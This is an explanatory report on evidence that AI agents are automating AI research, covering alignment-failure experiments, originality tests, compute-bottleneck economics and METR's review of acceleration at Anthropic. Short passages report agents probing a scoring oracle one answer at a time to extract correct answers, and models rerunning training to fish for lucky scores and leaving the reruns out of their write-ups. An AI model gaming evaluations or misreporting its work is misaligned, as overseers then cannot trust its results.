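For example, if the teacher scores 60 percent and a student trained on correct answers scores 80 percent, a method that gets the student to 75 percent recovers three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. The agents came up with the ideas, designed the experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

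The agents had some advantages. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents exploited this by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Even without such cheating, the 97 percent figure is probably somewhat too high because the agents were scored repeatedly on the same test.

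The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another method failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the model gained half a point, which could have been chance. The method they tried had recovered 78 percent, not 97 percent, and they suspect they implemented part of it poorly. The agents' ideas could still help at full scale, but a good result on small models doesn't guarantee that they will.

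People gave each agent the problem, the score and a different, rather vague direction to start from. Agents without these directions soon settled on the same few approaches and made slower progress.

### Ten alignment failures

A later Anthropic project, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more problems. Agents worked on ten kinds of behaviour that developers don't want from a model, including deception and sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the resulting model on three to five benchmarks. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly harmed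 the model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten failures in small open models. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains varied a lot. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the best methods closed 26 percent of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96 percent for reward hacking.

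Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming general abilities. First attempts often fail in this kind of work, so the comparison mostly shows the value of repeated attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also don't treat it as a direct contest.

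They also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, but this is weak evidence that agents no longer need people to guide them, because there was little left to decide. People had already picked the failures and benchmarks, and the agents mostly relied on published techniques. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed a single known approach. The choice of benchmarks also mattered, because when agents worked on only one, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests.

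In one part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the ECI, produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten failures, so its version of Opus 4.8 may have been much less safe in other respects.

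### What people and AI added to a public contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time. Entrants can change almost anything about the training, and a public record lists who contributed what. In April 2026, METR classified the contributions from humans and AI agents to see what researchers can learn from such contests about AI's effect on research.

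One of the largest human contributions was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the network during training. It cut the speedrun time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, or 21 percent, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents work on the speedrun without internet access, to keep them from relying too heavily on earlier entries. The models differed widely in how well they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

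This doesn't mean that the agents' work was poor. In an earlier Prime Intellect experiment, agents beat the human baseline. AI has also made a kernel used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The engineers who set that task said the AI's strategy was like that of the best humans but "executed better". Muon is also a demanding comparison, since few human entrants come up with anything as original.

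### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested originality more directly by asking models to match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They had to think of an idea, implement it, analyse the results and keep improving it until they succeeded or gave up.

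Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Accounting for that lowers the figure to 15 percent. Sol also seems to have copied the useful parts of its method from existing ones. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up. People therefore had to check the work closely, which would take up some of the time that using an AI as a researcher is supposed to save.

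GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, released while the study was under way, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when given the paper, so a lack of ideas can't be the only problem. A paper leaves out many small decisions about how to make a method work, and the models struggled with those as well.

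The Fable 5 result may understate what Anthropic's best models can do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limits Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Outside researchers who use the public version can't tell how much that limit lowers its score.

### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues ran their own test with no score to optimise. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, as well as chips for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They could judge the work better than an ordinary reviewer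 because they had spent months on the same questions.

| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What structure do a language model's personas have, and how can people control them? | How can a model that makes predictions from tables detect that its data has changed? |
| Spent on model use | $1,130 | $1,235 |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the human paper | 52 | 69 |
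| Overall grade | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The spending figures come from Buntz (2026), *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Both grades are clear rejections. The reviewers criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the dense writing.

The agents did all the engineering well. They set up the chips, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. This surprised the study's co-authors, since nine of the 11 who had predicted whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors thought it would. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

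The trouble began when early experiments gave disappointing results. The agent on the personas paper had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent on the TabPFN paper rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could work. David Africa, one of the human authors, noted that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

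Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their main AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither started again with a new approach. They also lost track of instructions over the six days, and both papers were over the conference's page limit.

A different model made many of the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding software, repeated the TabPFN project and again produced nothing new. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one on a larger scale or writing the paper.

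Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some members of the team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These limitations don't make it likely that the papers were good, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. But laboratories have released stronger models since July, and nobody has published a repeat of the test with them.

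AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. Conference reviewers also rarely check the details.

### Testing judgement separately

In a whole project, it can be hard to tell bad judgement from bad execution, so some researchers test judgement by itself. Anthropic looked at 129 moments between January and March 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour that held up the investigation. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than what the researcher had chosen to do. It preferred the proposal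 from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 percent of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, so the test makes the models look better than they would in everyday research. In another 127 moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would have the better idea in most decisions only if the researcher chose poorly in more than two thirds of them. The test still shows progress between models, because they all faced the same moments. It also suggests that Claude could help a researcher who is stuck, if the researcher can tell when to ask.

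Models have done less well at judging whole proposals. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. With so few pairs, a model guessing at random would do that well about one time in 25, and the chance that at least one of several guessing models would is higher. There is little sign so far that newer models are better at this. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

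*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares what AI agents would choose to study with what human researchers actually studied. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, the agents fell well short of matching the human choices. They were better at finding the directions a research community works on than at turning those directions into the concrete approaches the community later pursues.

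A test like this would penalise an agent for a good idea that no human had thought of. To check for this, experts rated proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings, so original ideas that the test missed probably don't explain the gap. The agents in the NeurIPS test had a similar weakness. They started with sensible hypotheses but made poor decisions about how to test them.

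### Whether judgement is a lasting obstacle

Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. Its comparison of next steps and the rapid improvement on related work give this view some support. Epoch AI once tested whether AI could do the job of one of its researchers, and the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models scored 65 percent on a wider set of the organisation's tasks, which included planning research projects. The two tests used different tasks and scoring, so comparing their results doesn't show how fast AI improved. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find fast improvement in abilities relevant to AI research, though they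 say these abilities are getting harder to measure.

The main reason to expect judgement to lag is that it is hard to score. A program can time a kernel in seconds, but learning whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months. Expert scores are also unreliable. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI reviewers could supply more feedback, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better researchers. But their study tested AI reviewers only on bad papers, so it can't rule out that the reviewers reject everything.

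Training on tasks that are easy to score could even make judgement lag behind other abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. Together with the model's score on *TASTE*, this suggests that judgement does not always improve along with other abilities. This evidence doesn't show that judgement will remain an obstacle for long. Most of these tests are less than a year old, and no laboratory has reported seriously trying and failing to train a model on research judgement.

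AI might speed up research a great deal even without good judgement. Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that are good at clearly scored tasks could do much of the work while people choose the goals. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

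Agents can partly make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste or just diversity, and their agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. But trying more ideas works best when experiments are cheap. At $2 an hour for a chip, testing 150 ideas for 30 minutes each costs $150. If each idea needed the 3,000 hours of chip time that Epoch AI gave each model, the search would cost $900,000. A researcher who could rule out half of the ideas in advance would then save $450,000.

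## Whether a shortage of computing power would hold AI researchers back

If AI could do everything a human researcher does, a laboratory could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones, but they would all have to test their ideas on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. This is because OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and models working on AI research tasks produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The estimate allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction and assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

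Even if OpenAI used all of its roughly 1.7 million chips for experiments and needed none to run the researchers themselves, each of the 20 million would get less than a tenth of a chip. An experiment that takes 40 hours on one chip would then take almost three weeks. Adding another 20 million researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips, unless they could find ways to learn more from fewer experiments.

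### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula that assumes a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- *F* is research effort.
- *K* is the compute available for experiments.
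- *L* is labour, from people or AI.
- *γ* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, here between compute and labour.

When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*).

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and a laboratory adds labour but no chips. If *σ* is 0.5, the exponent (*σ*−1)/*σ* is −1, so tripling labour raises output from 1 to 1/(½ + ½ × ⅓) = 1.5. The table gives results for other values.

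| Increase in labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If *σ* is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. In this example, the ceiling is 2 when *σ* is 0.5. The three cases give similar output when labour triples but very different output when it grows a millionfold, so ordinary changes in staffing are a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers could do.

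The results also depend on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. With that weight, the ceiling on output for a *σ* of 0.5 falls from 2 times the original level to 1.5 times. Even if *σ* is 1, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies output by only 4.6 instead of 10.

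### Two models with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as possible, its response to prices reveals *σ*. For example, if chips become half as expensive relative to staff, a laboratory with a *σ* of 2 will use four times as much compute per employee, but one with a *σ* of 0.5 will use 1.4 times as much.

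They fitted two models to the data. In the baseline model, research combines labour with compute, and the size of each experiment doesn't matter. This model gave a *σ* of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. The second model combines labour with near-frontier experiments, which get bigger as the company's main training runs do. It gave a *σ* of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

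The models give different results because chips got cheaper relative to staff while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the model's input is compute, that share grew as the input got cheaper, which we would expect if compute could replace labour. If the input is near-frontier experiments, the share grew as the input got more expensive, which we would expect if laboratories couldn't do without those experiments.

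The baseline model uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely. Both results also depend on a rough estimate of research compute. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Epoch AI's later breakdown suggests that OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research compute that year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't change the estimates as long as the true ratio stayed constant. If the true ratio changed over time, the near-frontier estimate could be far off, because using a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

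Most of the checks gave similar results, but a different way of calculating chip prices lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. Even at that value, with equal weights, research effort could grow about 300-fold before it reached the ceiling, so the two models would still give very different forecasts.

Later work has not settled the question. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still called these findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's October 2026 model uses a *σ* of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but he took that value from earlier models of economic growth. His *σ* measures how well one research task can replace another, and the model leaves out experimental compute.

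Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment in which researchers get randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, and note that using AI labour would make this cheaper. A laboratory could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### Learning more from each chip

Economists have much better data on other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing puts *σ* at 0.7, which with equal weights would limit the speed-up to five or six times. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such estimates probably overstate the problem for AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.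 In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory became as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

AI researchers could also run smaller experiments. If they can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether compute eventually becomes a bottleneck. To avoid that bottleneck, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

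Choosing experiments better also saves compute, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much. The study gave models eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and training language models. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same for every model, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

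Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, although the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since then. If this carried over to frontier research, better choices alone would soon make up for a considerable shortage of chips.

This result might not carry over to real research, which often lacks the quick, reliable scores these problems had. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or more, though with so few problems this could have been chance. None of the 540 submissions they examined contained a newly invented component. The models' final scores relative to the experts also improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, so the recent acceleration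 has been in how quickly models reach a good result, not in how good it is.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more thinking could replace some computing. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for experiments, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It spent the time predicting results, searching the literature and deciding when to stop a failing run. It used chips 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose 53 percent. The confidence interval includes the possibility of no efficiency gain, but this kind of evidence could eventually help estimate *σ* precisely.

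More efficient software also lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If models need half as much compute to reach a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But it can't run more near-frontier experiments, because the largest training runs use the same improvements. A laboratory that has enough compute for 20 experiments at 5 percent of the size of its main run still has enough for only 20 after its software becomes twice as efficient.

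Forethought replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic version of the objection. Even if a growing research workforce made up for the missing experiments, that would show that labour can partly replace them. The evidence is weaker for a future with fixed compute, because the total compute for experiments kept growing over that decade.

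Forethought concludes that *σ* is probably between 0.83 and 1, which with equal weights would put the ceiling at 32 or more times today's speed. It chose this range mainly because lower ceilings seemed implausible after conversations with AI researchers, so the range is an informed guess. A thousand times as much labour gives about 10 times the output at 0.83 and 32 times at 1, although Forethought expects little difference between the two ends of the range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

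Even if a shortage of computing power put a low ceiling on research speed, AI researchers would be useful. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or even millions of them would have a negligible effect on research. With a *σ* of 0.5 and equal weights, they could nearly double the speed of research, but they couldn't keep it accelerating.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

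The hardest problem for these replies is that some improvements barely help small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues point out that this limits what a laboratory can discover as well as what it can use. They estimate that two of the most important advances gave much larger gains in large training runs: the transformer, which is the network design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have dismissed both as minor improvements.

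Researchers can sometimes get around this by testing at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend. Suppose a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.2 times as efficient and a run of 10²¹ operations 1.5 times as efficient. If that factor keeps growing by a quarter with every tenfold increase in size, it will reach about 3.7 at 10²⁵ operations. The two small runs together use about a ten-thousandth of the compute of the large one. But the trend might level off, or a design might show no benefit until the run is much larger, and only a large experiment would reveal either.

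Nobody knows how common such cases are. Comparing how much capability improves at several fixed compute budgets would help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this measurement but leaves it for future work.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that much. Researchers already predict the results of large runs from very small ones, and AI might learn to do it better.

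### Data, human review and waiting time

Other shortages could slow AI researchers even if they had enough chips. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Models can produce their own training data where a computer can check the answers. This is partly possible in AI research, since an agent can change a training program and measure the result. Progress in a field such as biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive real-world experiments.

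People could also become the bottleneck. Human code review already delays work at Anthropic, and other tasks may prove hard to automate. Tadepalli's model gives a limit on research when AI supplies unlimited labour for 90 percent of tasks and people do the other 10 percent. If every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions, research can reach at most 10 times what the people could do alone. At his assumed *σ* of 0.61, which lets some tasks partly substitute for others, the limit is about 370 times. Automating more tasks raises the limit, so the importance of human review depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

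Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can last three months or more, so a laboratory that had to finish one run before starting the next could complete only about four a year. It could shorten the wait by making training more efficient, or avoid some of it by repeatedly improving an existing model with further training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach could help.

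Experiments that build on each other's results cause a similar delay. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. If each of ten discoveries needs a week of testing and depends on the one before, the project takes at least ten weeks, no matter how many researchers join it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a similar limit to the standard model of research, in which a large enough workforce can make almost any amount of progress at once. Epoch AI attributes the limit to how well researchers can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

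Extra AI labour may also stop helping before the chips run out. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. That budget paid for both chips and running the agents, so the agents seem to have run out of good ideas they could find, not just compute.

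### Growth spurts

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows because something else holds it back.

Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5 units, a further gain of 9 percent. No matter how much AI improves this process, it can't quite double overall efficiency unless it can improve the other one too.

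A spurt can also end because a component reaches a natural limit, as when code runs almost as fast as the chip allows. Other algorithms have improved by several factors of ten and could still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where checking a result takes little computing power, such as making trained models run faster, and smaller ones where it takes a lot, such as designing a new network. During a spurt, AI progress could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for only a few months. The acceleration could resume if AI learned to improve the component that had been holding progress back. To tell a spurt from a lasting acceleration, a laboratory would need to track which parts of training were improving and how much further each could improve.

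## Whether AI progress at the leading laboratories has sped up

A laboratory's models can start to improve faster for reasons other than AI doing research, such as more chips, better staff or a training method that gives a single large jump. AI might also take over much of the research without the models improving any faster than before, because good ideas get harder to find. Whether capability is rising faster and whether AI is the cause are therefore separate questions. The best evidence on both comes from Anthropic, where capability has probably risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, though how much of that speedup is due to AI is far less certain.

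### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Claude, which it used mostly to analyse data.

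The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that they found one because they hoped to.

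The public part of the case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### How much the estimate depends on the method

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR had to make before it could compare rates. Some of those choices matter more than the uncertainty in the scores.

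| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the old rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| The same, with uncertainty in the scores | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

One such choice is how to space easy and hard tasks on a single scale. A model that solves a few more of the hardest tasks gains only a few points if those tasks are close together on the scale, but many if they are far apart. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on this assumption. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores can't show which one is right.

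The estimated speed-up also depends on when it is assumed to have started. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes two trend fits that Anthropic made when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depended almost entirely on one very good model, and the next release, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend line.

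The unreleased models make it harder to believe that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed, though the public models alone leave that possibility open. METR dated the unreleased models from the day most employees could use them, and Mowshowitz reports that the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, adding newer models would have lowered the estimate.

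A slow period before October 2025 could also exaggerate the change. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, and the 15.5 points reflected a slow period, then growth of 29 points a year would be about 1.5 times normal rather than 1.9.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Nobody outside the companies can tell which explanation is correct. All of METR's estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. But a speedup of 1.1 times would be too small for most people to notice, while 2.9 times would be enormous.

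### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

AI probably did not start the acceleration. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Similarly, Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview's gains and reported that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI available at the time. METR thinks that by October 2026 AI had become the main reason progress was still fast. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

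Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right about their own teams. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". An 80 percent share would therefore have to come mostly from AI helping people rather than replacing them.

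Anthropic's own public estimate had been a little lower. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

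### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements from training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

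The redactions weaken the claim about AI's share the most. Outsiders can examine the benchmark scores and debate the slope, but the 80 percent figure rests largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Even full access would not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR disclosed two other details that affect how far to trust the result. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Also, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

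### Tadepalli's reply

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but not the much larger amount of compute used for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026), Tadepalli argues that this compute explains so much of the speed-up that AI accounts for less than half of it.

His reasoning starts from the company's incentives. If AI lets researchers write and launch many more experiments, each extra chip becomes more useful, because there are more good ideas waiting for it. A sensible company would respond by giving research more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

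software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes both human and AI work. If research compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by a factor of 1.9^(1/0.55), or about 3.2, to make progress 1.9 times as fast. If compute rises in step with labour, both need to rise only 1.9-fold, because the exponents add up to 1. The table shows some cases in between, with the credit divided on a logarithmic scale.

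| Rise in research compute beyond its old path | Rise in labour needed for 1.9 times the progress | Labour's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 times | 100% |
| 1.25 times | 2.7 times | 84% |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 72% |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 55% |

Tadepalli assumes the last row. He then applies the 55 percent to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. This attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute, with the remaining 20 percent still attributed to other causes.

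The interviews give his argument some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, quotes one of Anthropic's researchers as saying they were "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and compute. A team limited partly by compute would ask for more chips.

Whether it got them is unclear. Tadepalli assumes that extra compute costs no more than the compute a company already has. If the price rises as the company buys more, the company will add less, and AI will account for a larger share of the joint gain. By his figures, as Barlark gives them, that share would reach 80 percent only if every doubling of compute made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive. Anthropic does pay significantly more for short-term capacity than under its long contracts, but it hasn't said how much more.

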